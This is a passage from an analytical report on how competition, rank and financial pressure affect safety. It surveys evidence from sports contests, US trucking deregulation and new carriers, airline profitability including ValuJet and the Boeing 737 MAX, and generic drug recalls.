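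Risk-taking rose from first place to sixth and then declined. An athlete in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kg more than the same athlete would in first, which is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Beyond 17th place, athletes took no more risk than the leader. The athletes who took the most risk were therefore close behind the leaders and still had a realistic chance of a medal, which fits the prediction that laggards gamble only if they are capable of catching up. Risk-taking also jumped between third place, the last to earn a medal, and fourth.

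The leaders chose lighter weights, but at a given weight, an athlete was at least 10% more likely to succeed when ranked sixth than when ranked first. Genakos and Pagliero found that fatigue did not explain the difference, and they suspect psychological pressure. Counting only failed lifts would therefore have overstated how reckless the leaders were.

Biathlon involves a trade-off closer to the one between safety and speed. Athletes ski hard to a shooting range, where they need a steady hand, and they lose time for every missed shot. Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022), in *Competition and Risk-Taking*, analysed 130 World Cup races and found that skiing the last stretch before the final shooting round one standard deviation faster was associated with about 6% more missed shots. Athletes skied this stretch faster when more rivals were close to them and when the nearest rivals were closer, even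 after allowing for rank. The athletes' own appetite for risk, measured in a survey, did not explain the result.

Close rivals seem to matter more than the total number of competitors. In the weightlifting data, a cluster of competitors with similar scores led athletes to announce heavier weights, while ten extra competitors anywhere in the field added only 0.08 kg. The number of competitors can still matter in a small group. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) ran laboratory contests in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the first rounds of the most competitive version, fewer than 10% of players did so. Players took less risk when the contest had fewer competitors, and when they no longer saw what the winners had chosen.

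A competitor can also take risks to keep a position. *Competitive Crowding and Risk Taking in a Tournament* (Bothner, Kang and Stuart, 2007) reports that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, crashed more often between 1990 and 2003 when lower-ranked rivals were close enough to overtake them in the standings. Pressure from below had a larger effect than pressure from above, especially when the order changed little from race to race. *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (Nishihata and Otani, 2024) found that both kinds of pressure led athletes in amateur bench-press competitions to attempt heavier weights, and that those trying to overtake someone were also more likely to fail. A leader with a close pursuer may therefore be at least as willing to take risks as a follower.

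*Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* examines professional teams that began a two-stage contest from unequal positions. The results did not support the theoretical expectation that trailing teams would take more risks in the final stage because they had little to lose.

### From players to companies

In the AI race experiment, every player had exactly one rival and nobody could go bankrupt, so neither the number of competitors nor financial trouble can explain why some players took more risks than others. This is a clear advantage over data from real industries. But the players' positions depended on their own earlier choices, so it is hard to tell whether being behind changed anyone's decisions. A researcher could solve this by tossing a coin to decide who starts a step ahead.

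*Social Reference Points and Risk Taking* reports a laboratory experiment that did assign people's relative position. Before making a risky choice, participants saw how much another person would earn, an amount fixed in advance. They were less cautious when the other person earned more. This is better evidence that being behind can itself make people bolder, though the choice was a personal gamble, not a move in a race.

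A prize of £2 is also far less than a company can win or lose. Larger stakes might make people more careful, or they might make losing harder to accept. Professionals may also care about rank for its own sake. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*, tested 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Professionals who were doing badly took more risk when they saw a ranking, even if their pay did not depend on it, whereas students responded only when pay depended on rank. Executives may therefore react more strongly to falling behind than online volunteers do.

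A company's decisions also involve more people. An engineer or a lawyer can stop a release that the chief executive wants, and a sales department can push for one that the engineers oppose. An experiment with individuals cannot show who usually prevails.

A setback in the AI race harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment leaves out the harm an accident can do to others. People might be more or less careful with a stranger's life than with £2 of their own. Players also could not learn from a rival's accident, because setbacks came only after the last round. The experiment therefore cannot test whether a follower would wait and let the leader discover the dangers.

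## Trucking: the safety record of new companies

In a real market, unlike in a laboratory race, some companies start decades after others. Until 1980, a company that wanted to carry other people's goods between US states needed a licence from the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which admitted few newcomers. Established companies met in groups to set prices. Traynor writes in *The effect of the 1980 Motor Carrier Reform Act on highway safety* that the act removed virtually all barriers to entry and gave companies much more freedom over prices. The number of licensed companies roughly doubled in six years, to about 37,000.

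Researchers can compare new trucking companies with established ones in the same year. Both groups face the same number of rivals and work under the same rules, so any difference in their safety must have another cause. That cause could still be money, inexperience or a selection effect. The comparison also cannot show how leaders differ from followers, because all established companies are grouped together.

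Corsi (2012), in *Retrospective Analysis of Motor Carrier Safety Under Economic Deregulation*, describes fears that deregulation would thin profits and leave less for maintenance and training, that competition would push drivers past their legal working hours, and that new companies would run old trucks with poorly qualified staff. Yet the rate of fatal truck crashes fell 77%, from 4.58 per 100 million miles in 1975 to 1.04 in 2009. Corsi sees no direct link between deregulation and greater risk. But safer vehicles and roads could have hidden a harmful effect, and new companies can have much worse safety records than old ones even while the national average improves.

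### The safety learning curve

Corsi and Fanara (1988), in *Deregulation, New Entrants, and the Safety Learning Curve*, tested the fear that new trucking companies are less safe. They used federal safety reviews of licensed carriers from September 1986 to April 1988 and grouped the carriers by licence date. *Background to New Entrant Safety Fitness Assurance Process* (2000), a review by the Volpe Center, a government research centre, reproduces their results.

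| | Licensed before July 1980 | Licensed July 1980 to 1984 | Licensed 1985 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Has an effective system to control drivers' hours | 37.0% | 35.0% | 16.8% |
| Follows vehicle inspection procedures | 40.7% | 46.8% | 29.3% |
| Has a driver safety training programme | 33.7% | 32.0% | 17.4% |

The newest carriers crashed 47% more often per mile than the oldest, and about half as many of them trained their drivers in safety. Carriers with three to six years of experience were close to the oldest group. Corsi and Fanara called this pattern a safety learning curve and recommended that the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) license new carriers only after they showed they had a programme for managing risk.

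They did not follow any company over time, however, so a selection effect could have produced the same pattern.

The Volpe Center repeated the comparison twice with Corsi's help, on wider sets of carriers. In the 1995 version, crash rates fell from 0.505 per million miles in a carrier's first year to 0.411 after ten years, but the researchers later found that they had mistakenly counted only preventable crashes and that the official definition of a crash had changed partway through their data. Carriers' official safety ratings were unrelated to their age.

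The second attempt, the Volpe Center's *New Entrant Safety Research* (1998), found that carriers got better at obeying rules with experience, but found no such learning curve for crashes. According to the Federal Highway Administration's short version of the study, which has the same title, the youngest carriers had 0.76 crashes per million miles, those aged five to six years had 0.82, and those over eight years had 0.67. Violations of the most serious safety-management rules fell from 129 per 1,000 drivers in the first year to 33 in the next two years and 3 after the eighth.

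Part of that steep fall may come from measuring violations per driver. A company that lacks a required programme commits one violation whether it has two drivers or two hundred, and new companies are small, so their rate looks high.

The crash figures have a different weakness. The researchers counted each carrier's age from its federal registration, but when they surveyed newly registered carriers, they found that some had been operating long before they registered. Late registration was most common among businesses that carry their own goods, such as builders and retailers, many of which did not consider themselves trucking companies. Including experienced carriers in the "new" group would make new carriers look safer than they are, and the Volpe Center suggests this partly explains the unclear result.

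### Carriers with two crashes

Another Volpe Center study, *Analysis of New Entrant Motor Carrier Safety Performance and Compliance Using SafeStat* (Wright, 2000), found a larger difference in March 2000. It used SafeStat, the government's scoring system for carriers, which ranked them on several kinds of safety and marked the worst quarter in each as deficient. Among carriers registered for less than two years, 47.7% were deficient on crashes, compared with 23.7% of experienced carriers. On driver safety, which covers violations such as speeding or working too many hours, the figures were 55.2% and 26.9%.

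The crash figures have a serious flaw, because SafeStat scored only carriers with at least two crashes. Most new carriers have one or two trucks, and very few carriers that small have two crashes in two years.

Suppose every truck in the country is equally safe and crashes once every 20 years on average. Over two years, about 5 in every 1,000 one-truck carriers would have two or more crashes. Only those few would receive a score, and their crash rate would be at least 20 times the true one. Nearly every carrier with 100 trucks would also receive a score, but its crash rate would be close to the true one. New carriers would be overrepresented in the worst quarter even though their trucks were no more dangerous. Corsi describes SafeStat as adjusting for size, which may reduce the distortion, but no adjustment can include the thousands of small carriers that had no crashes and therefore no score.

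The driver figures are the better evidence that new carriers were less safe. They come from roadside inspections, traffic stops and company reviews, so they do not depend on a carrier having crashed.

The gap between new and experienced carriers was much smaller for vehicle condition, with 34.1% of new carriers and 27.1% of experienced ones deficient. On roadside vehicle inspections, a carrier's home country mattered far more than whether it was new. About 59% of both new and experienced Mexican carriers were in the worst quarter, compared with 8.6% of new Canadian carriers and 7.0% of experienced ones. Many of the new Mexican and Canadian carriers had years of experience at home, under different rules and enforcement.

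### Twice the crashes after 18 months of supervision

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates US trucking, now monitors each new carrier for 18 months and audits its safety management. *New Entrant Training and Testing* (Stowe, 2024) presents the agency's comparison of about 174,000 carriers that completed this programme between 2015 and 2020 with about 697,000 established carriers of similar size. In the two years after completing it, the newer carriers had 8.64 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with 4.26 for established carriers. They had 0.26 fatal crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with 0.14.

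This comparison is stronger than the one from 2000 because it has no two-crash threshold and the newer carriers had already survived the period in which the worst companies might close. But it counts crashes per vehicle rather than per mile. If new owners drive their trucks more to pay for them, some of the difference comes from the extra miles.

Stowe also reports that the share of fatal truck and bus crashes involving new carriers rose from 4.6% in 2017 to 7.4% in 2022, when crashes involving them killed 494 people. Much of the increase may come from growth in the number of new carriers, which can raise the share even if new carriers are no more dangerous than before. According to FreightWaves' *FMCSA data shows rise in crash rates among new-entrant carriers*, new registrations averaged 8,500 a month in 2019 and 17,000 a month in 2021, mostly companies with a single truck.

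The same article quotes an FMCSA statistician who followed the carriers that entered in 2018 and found that they had few crashes in their first year and more later. This doesn't necessarily contradict the learning curve, because a company that registers in October has only three months in which to crash that year, and it may buy more trucks later.

Stowe's figures are about newly registered companies, although FreightWaves' *Crash data involving new truck, bus drivers getting worse* describes them as being about newly licensed drivers. The driver may have spent 20 years working for someone else. Such a person lacks experience of running a company, which includes scheduling maintenance, keeping records and refusing a load that cannot legally arrive on time.

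### Unwilling or inexperienced

If new carriers are unsafe because they don't know what to do, a short course should help them. FMCSA tried this twice in Montana, and describes the results in *Overview of Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Safety Training Research* (2015). In 2005–06, an instructor spent half a day with the owner or manager of each of 221 new carriers. The instructor then suggested that they prepare the records the regulator requires and have someone check them in a mock audit, and just over half did so.

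Over the following years, carriers that took the training had 0.06 to 0.065 crashes per driver, whether or not they did the homework, while new carriers without the training had 0.112. Only those that did the homework performed significantly better at roadside inspections.

The second course, in 2010–12, taught owners in groups and added advice on staying in business. Trained carriers had 0.067 crashes per driver and the others had 0.085, so the trained carriers' rate was 21% lower. Stowe's slides describe the benefit as nearly 30% fewer crashes per driver and give a more exact figure of 26.87%, but that is how much higher the untrained carriers' rate was. The difference is significant only at the 90% level, a weaker standard than researchers usually apply.

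Owners volunteered for both courses, so it is hard to tell whether the teaching made a difference. Owners who gave up half a day to learn safety rules were probably more careful to begin with, and FMCSA drew its comparison group from carriers in nearby states that had not been asked whether they wanted to attend. Offering places by lottery would have avoided this problem.

Trained carriers also lasted longer. In the second trial, 6.5% of them stopped operating within 600 days, compared with 22.5% of the others. Closures on that scale could by themselves produce much of a learning curve. If the 22.5% that closed had crashed twice as often as the rest, the group's average crash rate would have fallen by 18% after they closed, even if no company had improved.

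Willingness also depended on enforcement. During the second trial, FMCSA was busy introducing a new monitoring system, fell behind on its audits and made them easier to pass. New carriers concluded that they didn't need to worry about the audit, and the share that agreed to attend the course fell from 59% to 8%, though their need to learn had presumably not changed. About 85% of those that attended still completed the homework.

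FMCSA expects some owners to resist even compulsory training. It also warns of "reincarnated" carriers, which close and register again as if they were new. A company that does this to escape a bad record is classed as a new entrant despite having plenty of experience.

EHS Today's *NTSB*, a news item on a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, describes a crash in which a trainee working for a new carrier pulled onto an interstate too slowly in a truck with an unlit trailer. The trainee had taken cocaine, and the co-driver who should have been supervising was in the sleeping compartment. The investigators blamed the trainee's inexperience and impairment, and faulted the company for poor oversight and FMCSA for its handling of new carriers.

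Miller and Saldanha (2018), in *An Exploratory Investigation of New Entrant Motor Carriers' Longitudinal Safety Performance*, followed a large sample of new carriers over time, which the older studies had not done. The data supported their prediction that new carriers would follow one of two safety paths. The path also depended on a company's size. A single learning curve therefore averages companies that develop differently, and a policy designed for the average newcomer may suit neither group.

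Most of this evidence suggests that inexperience is a large part of the problem, and that a smaller group of owners will not spend time on safety unless someone checks. Customers do some of this checking. Corsi cites court cases that held freight brokers responsible for choosing unsafe carriers. These rulings give brokers a reason to look at a carrier's record, but a company with one truck may go years with hardly any inspections and so have little record to look at.

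### Carriers short of money

New carriers are often short of money. *The Relationship between Motor Carrier Financial Performance and Safety Performance* (Britto, Corsi and Grimm, 2010) compared the finances of 657 carriers with their SafeStat results and found evidence linking a stronger financial position to better safety. These carriers filed annual financial reports, so few of them can have been one-truck newcomers. The finding therefore suggests that finances matter for safety even among established companies.

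This evidence does not show how much of the newcomers' poor record comes from lack of money. A company that cannot afford repairs should do worst on the condition of its trucks, but in Wright's study new carriers came closest to experienced ones on that measure. They lagged furthest behind on driver behavior, which fits weak management better than lack of money. However, drivers who work illegal hours to make loan payments would produce the same pattern.

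Money could also affect safety through pay, because a richer carrier can hire and keep better drivers. BGSU's *Higher truck driver pay is linked to safer roads*, a university news item, describes a study of more than 40,000 carriers in which the link between pay and crashes depended on labour market conditions. The National Academies warn that comparisons of how carriers pay their drivers can mislead, because a carrier's finances and its managers' concern for safety may influence both the pay and the safety record. The same objection applies to studies of profit, since good managers may both increase profits and prevent crashes without one causing the other.

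### A rule that measured only working hours

US rules limit how long a truck driver may work, and for decades drivers recorded their own hours on paper. From 18 December 2017, nearly all trucks had to carry an electronic logging device, whose records are much harder to falsify. The government had estimated that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and save 26 lives a year.

Many large carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the new rule barely affected them. *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) compares changes at small carriers with changes at eight of these large ones between January 2017 and September 2018. This comparison cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as bad weather. The paper uses data from four million roadside inspections and every crash that met the federal reporting threshold.

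According to a University of Arkansas summary, carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the hours rules after the rule took effect, but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely. Their crashes did not fall and may have increased.

This is probably because most of these drivers earn more the further they drive. A driver who used to drive twelve hours at an average of 60 miles an hour, and hide the twelfth, must average about 65 to cover the same distance in eleven. Criminologists call it offence displacement when closer monitoring of one offence leads people to commit another that is less closely monitored.

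*Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an article for MH&L News, gives the raw numbers. Before the mandate, inspectors found deliberate hours violations in 10.6% of inspections of drivers who run their own truck as a business. The share fell to 8.0% under light enforcement and to 6.0% after strict enforcement began in April 2018. These drivers' unsafe-driving violations rose from 248 a week in 2017 to 356 a week in the same months of 2018, and their crashes rose by 11.6%. At large carriers, unsafe-driving violations rose by 6.5%, while crashes fell by an amount that could be due to chance.

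More small trucks on the road could explain some of these increases, so the researchers adjusted for freight spending, new registrations and the number of inspections. They still found no improvement in small carriers' crashes relative to those of large ones, though the evidence that crashes rose is weaker.

The rule improved small carriers' compliance with limits on working hours, but speeding increased. A regulator that looked only at hours would have concluded that these carriers had become much safer. The net effect depends on which offence is more dangerous, and the University of Arkansas notes that research links fatal truck crashes much more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue. The rule also did not remove the pressure to cover more miles. Scott and colleagues suggest more flexible hours, because small carriers lose much of their legal working time waiting at warehouses, while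 large carriers can leave a trailer there and drive away with another.

Steve Bryan, who ran the trucking data company Vigillo, disputed the finding on speeding but not those on crashes. He told the trade magazine CCJ that speeding violations across the industry had fallen dramatically between the eight months before April 2018 and the eight months after. He attributed the drop to many carriers having bought the logging devices as part of larger systems that also report a truck's speed to the office.

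Both findings could be right if speeding fell where a manager could see it and rose among owners who drive alone, as offence displacement would predict. But Scott and colleagues found hardly any change in unsafe driving at large carriers, so a fall at those companies cannot easily explain Bryan's result. Bryan also compared different seasons, counted only speeding and included the first months of the new rule in his "before" period, while Scott and colleagues compared the same months of two years and counted several kinds of unsafe driving.

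## Aviation: airlines short of money and a manufacturer under pressure from a rival

Aviation is a good industry for testing whether financial slack affects safety. Large US airlines report their accounts to the government and aircraft accidents are hard to hide, so researchers can compare an airline's finances in one year with its accidents in the next. Aviation is less useful for studying competitive rank, because few studies record whether an airline was ahead of its competitors or behind them.

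### Thin profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose measured financial health mainly by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax. Rose used the previous year's margin because a crash is expensive and could itself lower the margin in the year it happened. The statistical model controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, its share of international flights, the hazards of flying in Alaska, and year-to-year changes that affected all airlines.

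An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with an accident rate 7.4% lower. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the effect was larger and more certain when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years. This helps to answer an objection to the trucking studies, that good managers may both make money and prevent crashes. Lasting differences in management between airlines would not explain why an airline's accident rate fell when its own profits rose, though an airline's management can also change over thirty years.

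The effect depended heavily on the airline's size. The table below uses Rose's estimates from comparing each airline with itself over time to show what happened when its margin was 10 percentage points lower. An incident is a hazardous event less serious than an accident.

| Airline size | Departures a year | Change in accident rate, 1957–86 | Change in reported incident rate, 1981–86 |
|---|---|---|---|
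| Small | Under 75,000 | +32% | +52% |
| Medium | 75,000 to 225,000 | +20% | +31% |
| Large | Over 225,000 | +7%, could be chance | −7% |

The study left out commuter airlines and most regional ones, so even its "small" airlines were large by the industry's standards. The incident figures are certain enough to prove that size matters, though the accident figures alone are not.

Rose suggests that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airline safety, may watch the largest airlines more closely, or that these airlines can borrow more easily in a bad year. Fear of losing customers is a less convincing explanation. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* cites research finding that airlines involved in US crashes from 1960 to 1985 lost only about 10–15% of one month's traffic. Savage argues that passengers can recognise a notorious airline but can't tell the ordinary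 ones apart.

### Counting near misses

Accidents are so rare that an airline's record is weak evidence of its current habits. At three accidents per million departures, an airline with 100,000 flights a year has a 74% chance of having no accidents in a given year. If its accident rate doubled, the chance would still be 55%. Fatal accidents are rarer still, at about one every six years per airline in Rose's data.

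Incidents were about 29 times as common as accidents in the 1980s, but many are reported by the airlines themselves, so a careful airline may look worse because it reports more of them. Rose found that international flights had only 1–5% of the incidents expected on similar domestic flights, although they had more accidents. Many incidents abroad probably never reached the FAA. If airlines short of money also hide more of their incidents, the true link between profit and safety is stronger than it appears in the table.

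Pilots see some problems that do not appear in the official figures. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) describes a 1986 survey by the pilots' union. One pilot in ten reported frequent pressure to break the rules by flying with equipment out of order, and another four in ten reported occasional pressure. Savage and a colleague found that pilots at loss-making airlines were more likely to say that maintenance had got worse. Savage notes that the union was not neutral, but that does not explain why its members' answers varied with their employers' finances.

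Yet the early 1980s, when several well-known airlines were close to bankruptcy, included some of the safest years on record. Savage offers two explanations. Rose's accident result may come mostly from the 1960s and 1970s, when richer airlines could buy safer jets sooner. Or a failing airline may still have, for a while, the trained pilots, newer aircraft and full stock of spare parts it paid for in better times. In that case, accidents would come too late to appear in a study that looks only one year ahead.

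### Later tests of the link

Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, repeated the test on US airlines after deregulation. According to Savage, they studied 30 airlines from 1980 to 2002, and their results closely resembled Rose's. Less profitable airlines had more accidents, but the link was statistically detectable only among regional airlines, not major ones.

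Dionne and co-authors studied 120 Canadian airlines and got a different result, which Savage also describes. Among the smaller airlines, those with higher margins had more accidents, and those that spent more on maintenance had fewer. Airlines whose debts exceeded their assets had worse safety records than solvent ones. A high margin can be a sign of skimping, since cutting maintenance raises that year's profit. Insolvency may be a better measure of financial trouble, because the owners of an insolvent airline have little left to lose.

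Safety may depend on an airline's financial targets as well as its profits. A Brigham Young University news release describes a study by Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in their own recent past. For every 10% by which results differed from the airline's target, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. This conflicts with the idea that the poorest airlines are the most dangerous. An airline just short of its target may have more reason to cut safety spending, because a small cut can still be enough to reach the target.

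Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, studied costs that affect all airlines at once. Between 1990 and 2014, a 10% rise in fuel prices was followed three months later by an 8–9% rise in US airline accidents and serious incidents. Bad management cannot explain the pattern, because no airline sets the world price of fuel. But the result is fragile, because it appeared only with a delay of exactly three months. Stamolampros also tested whether safety changed as a few airlines came to hold more of the market, which concerns competition rather than money. There were fewer accidents when the market became more concentrated, but the evidence was weak.

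### New airlines after deregulation

The US government stopped controlling airline fares and routes after 1978, and dozens of new airlines started up. In the first study of them, Kanafani and Keeler compared 25 new airlines with 20 established ones between 1982 and 1985. Savage reports that the new ones were no worse on accidents, inspections or near collisions, and may have spent relatively more on maintenance. However, the new group included Braniff and Continental, two old airlines that had just come out of bankruptcy.

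The next generation of airlines did worse. *Aviation Safety* (1996), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared airlines up to five years old with older ones between 1990 and 1994. In its figures, a "large" airline is one that flies aircraft with more than 30 seats.

| Rate per 100,000 departures | New large | Established large | New commuter | Established commuter |
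|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 1.35 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Incidents | 11.5 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| FAA enforcement actions | 64.3 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 6.2 |

The high accident rate for new large airlines is based on about four accidents, so the incident rate, which is based on 34 events, is more reliable. The enforcement figure exaggerates the gap, because the FAA inspected new large airlines about three times as often per flight as established ones. Per inspection, new large airlines drew roughly two and a half times as many enforcement actions as established ones. The average describes few of the new large airlines well, because ten of them accounted for three-quarters of the actions against the group and eight had none.

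New large airlines had over three times as many incidents per flight in their second year as in their first, and new commuter airlines had their highest rate in their third year. FAA officials told GAO that fleets may have grown faster than the airlines' ability to train staff and maintain aircraft, which would mean that early success made new airlines more dangerous.

### ValuJet

ValuJet, a low-fare airline based in Atlanta, began flying in October 1993 with two aircraft and had 47 about two years later. It was highly profitable in 1995 and was not short of money. It kept costs down partly by paying other companies to maintain its aircraft.

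According to GAO, FAA inspectors found 35 violations at ValuJet in October 1994. The airline had flown one aircraft with broken cargo-door locks and another more than 140 times with a leaking hydraulic line, and was fined $8,500 for those two violations. A second detailed inspection, in September 1995, found 58 violations, including the lack of a required programme for checking whether the airline's maintenance worked. Up to the end of 1994, ValuJet had 40% more incidents per flight than the average new large airline, but the FAA inspected it about a third as often.

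The FAA began a special review of ValuJet in February 1996, and a preliminary report on 6 May listed 130 findings. Five days later a ValuJet aircraft caught fire and crashed near Miami, killing all 110 people aboard. The fire started among oxygen generators that a maintenance contractor had wrongly packed as cargo. The airline agreed to stop flying in June and resumed on 30 September with a much smaller fleet.

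GAO reported that many of the airlines the FAA chose for closer inspection in the mid-1980s contracted out much of their maintenance, had recently expanded or had financial problems. The first two of these warning signs also applied to ValuJet. ValuJet grew faster than the FAA's oversight of it, and the agency's national guidelines did not call for extra inspections of new airlines. Another GAO report found that after deregulation the FAA had cut its inspection force and put certifying new airlines ahead of checking existing ones. Stricter inspections could have made ValuJet choose between buying aircraft and fixing the ones it had.

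### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its A320 with engines that burn about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering a completely new aircraft to replace its 737, a design from the 1960s. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 aircraft from the A320 family. The next month Boeing launched the 737 MAX, an updated 737 with new engines, which it could deliver sooner and more cheaply than a new design.

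The 737 MAX sold well. That November the Indonesian airline Lion Air signed a $22 billion order that included 201 of them, at the time the largest single order in Boeing's history. A MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018 and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. The fullest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

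The larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some situations, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On the Lion Air flight, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots fought to keep the nose up.

Several of Boeing's choices had a commercial reason:

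- **Training.** Boeing set out to design an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly after a short computer course, without time in a simulator. This made the MAX cheaper for airlines to adopt. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.
- **Disclosure.** A prominent new system might have led the FAA to require more training. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a plan to downplay MCAS, the removal of references to it from pilots' material, and Boeing's rejection of a warning light for it.
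- **Certification.** Boeing applied for approval of the MAX as a change to an existing aircraft, and the FAA exempted it from some newer rules. One of these would have required a modern system for alerting the crew to faults, which Boeing said would cost more than $10 billion.
- **Schedule.** Managers displayed a clock that counted down to the programme's deadlines. They also turned down a system that could have cross-checked the aircraft's sensors, citing its cost and the extra training it might require.

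JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) names production pressures as one of five main factors in the committee's findings, along with faulty assumptions about the design and a culture of concealment.

Boeing maintained that the MAX had complied with FAA rules, and the FAA agreed. The committee accepted this and concluded that the rules were inadequate. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would treat an MCAS failure like any other unwanted movement of the tail and switch off the electric motor that drives it. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit of the Lion Air aircraft did recognise the problem the day before the crash, and he told the crew which switches to use. But the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. Both pilots on the next flight had more than 4,000 hours on 737s but did not find the solution in time. In a 2021 settlement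 with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

The records show that managers weighed cost and schedule when they made these choices, but they cannot show what Boeing would have done without the A320neo. Even without a serious rival, Boeing might have updated the old 737 because that was the cheapest option, and avoided simulator training for the same reason. Airbus faced the same rivalry without a comparable disaster, so rivalry alone is not enough to cause one. However, Airbus also had an easier task, because the A320 sits higher off the ground and has more room for large engines. Investigators studied the MAX because it crashed, and there has been no similar 18-month inquiry into aircraft that manufacturers rushed out to match a rival but that flew safely.

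### Behind, poor or afraid of losing a lead

Boeing earned about $4 billion in 2011, enough to pay for more testing without risking its survival. It had not long been behind either, since it and Airbus had shared the market for this size of aircraft for years. But the A320neo threatened to put Boeing behind on fuel use, the measure its customers cared about most, and each month without a response could lose it orders for years. In models of technology races, the same threat of falling behind makes a leader less careful when a rival is close.

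Small airlines with thin margins could not easily pay for maintenance in a bad year, whatever their rivals were doing. ValuJet had money and customers but lacked the organisation to look after 47 aircraft. None of this evidence shows that being behind by itself makes a firm less safe, because the airline studies measured size and profit, not rank. Size is a poor substitute for rank, since the six airlines in Rose's large group included Eastern, which was in severe financial difficulty by the early 1980s.

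A regulator would also need different evidence for airlines than for a manufacturer like Boeing. It can identify an airline that may be cutting maintenance from falling margins or insolvency, and one that may have outgrown its staff from a fleet that doubles within a year. Boeing's 2011 accounts would have given no warning, but its sales contracts already put a price of $1 million per aircraft on a safety decision about pilot training.

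## Pharmaceuticals: price competition and the race for approval

Companies that make a generic drug, a copy of a medicine whose patents no longer protect it, all sell the same molecule. They compete mostly on price, whereas an airline can also win customers with a better timetable and an aircraft maker with a more efficient engine. Patients cannot see how carefully a factory made a tablet, so a company that spends more on quality will struggle to charge more. Generic drug makers also race each other, because US law gives a valuable reward to the first company that files to copy a drug.

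### More makers, more serious recalls

Until 1984, a company that wanted to copy a drug in the US had to run its own long and expensive trials. The Hatch-Waxman Act of that year replaced the trials with proof that the copy is bioequivalent, meaning it delivers the same amount of the same substance to the body at the same rate. Many more makers entered the market and prices fell, as Congress had intended.

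Economic theory does not settle how price competition affects quality. When a regulator fixes prices, firms can compete only on quality, so competition raises it. When firms set their own prices, some models predict that competition lowers quality and others that it raises it. In *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry* (2018), Ball, Shah and Wowak used recalls to test the question. They measured competition with the Orange Book, an annual list of drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Their data cover 939 recalls at 64 firms from 2002 to 2014, according to a University of Notre Dame news release, *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry may put patients at serious health risk* (Roddel, 2018).

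The FDA sorts recalls into three classes. Class I covers defects that could kill or seriously injure a patient, and Class II mostly covers those that could cause reversible harm. Class III covers defects that are unlikely to hurt anyone, such as a small labelling error. Managers have little choice about announcing a recall for a serious defect, but they can often decide whether a minor one needs a recall.

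Firms that faced more competition had more of the serious recalls caused by manufacturing problems and fewer of the minor ones. If competition had affected only manufacturing quality, both kinds of recall should have moved in the same direction. Ball and colleagues conclude that firms under pressure relax their standards and may also keep quiet about defects when they can.

For example, suppose a factory makes 20 batches a year with serious defects and 20 with minor ones, and its managers recall all the serious ones and 15 of the minor ones. New rivals then push prices down, the factory cuts maintenance, and the defective batches rise to 25 of each kind. If the managers still recall every batch with serious defects but only 10 with minor ones, total recalls stay at 35. A regulator who looked only at that total would see no change, even though the number of defective batches had risen by a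 quarter.

A generic drug maker cannot save money by changing the drug itself, but it has much freedom in how it manufactures the drug. For example, FDA rules require a company to train its staff but do not specify how thoroughly. Medical Xpress' *Price competition for generic drugs linked to increase in manufacturing-related recalls* (2018) quotes Shah's list of likely savings: fewer or less experienced workers, less frequent servicing of machines, and cheaper ingredients.

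The study measured the number of competing products, not any firm's rank, and it cannot fully separate the effect of more rivals from the effect of money. Drugs with many makers also tend to be old, and may come from old production lines that would have failed more often anyway. The missing minor recalls fit concealment well, but only factory records could show that the defects existed.

### The same drug from different factories

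Researchers can get around some of these difficulties by comparing copies of the same drug, but they have seldom known where a given tablet was made. Ball (2025) testified to the US Senate that without this knowledge it is almost impossible to study what makes a drug's quality poor. Noh, Gray, Ball, Wright and Park found a source that gave the location, and linked it to reports of harm to patients. They matched 2,443 generics made in the US and in emerging economies on strict criteria of equivalence. India made 93% of the drugs from emerging economies, according to Technology Networks' *Generic Drugs Produced in India Linked to More Severe Adverse Events*.

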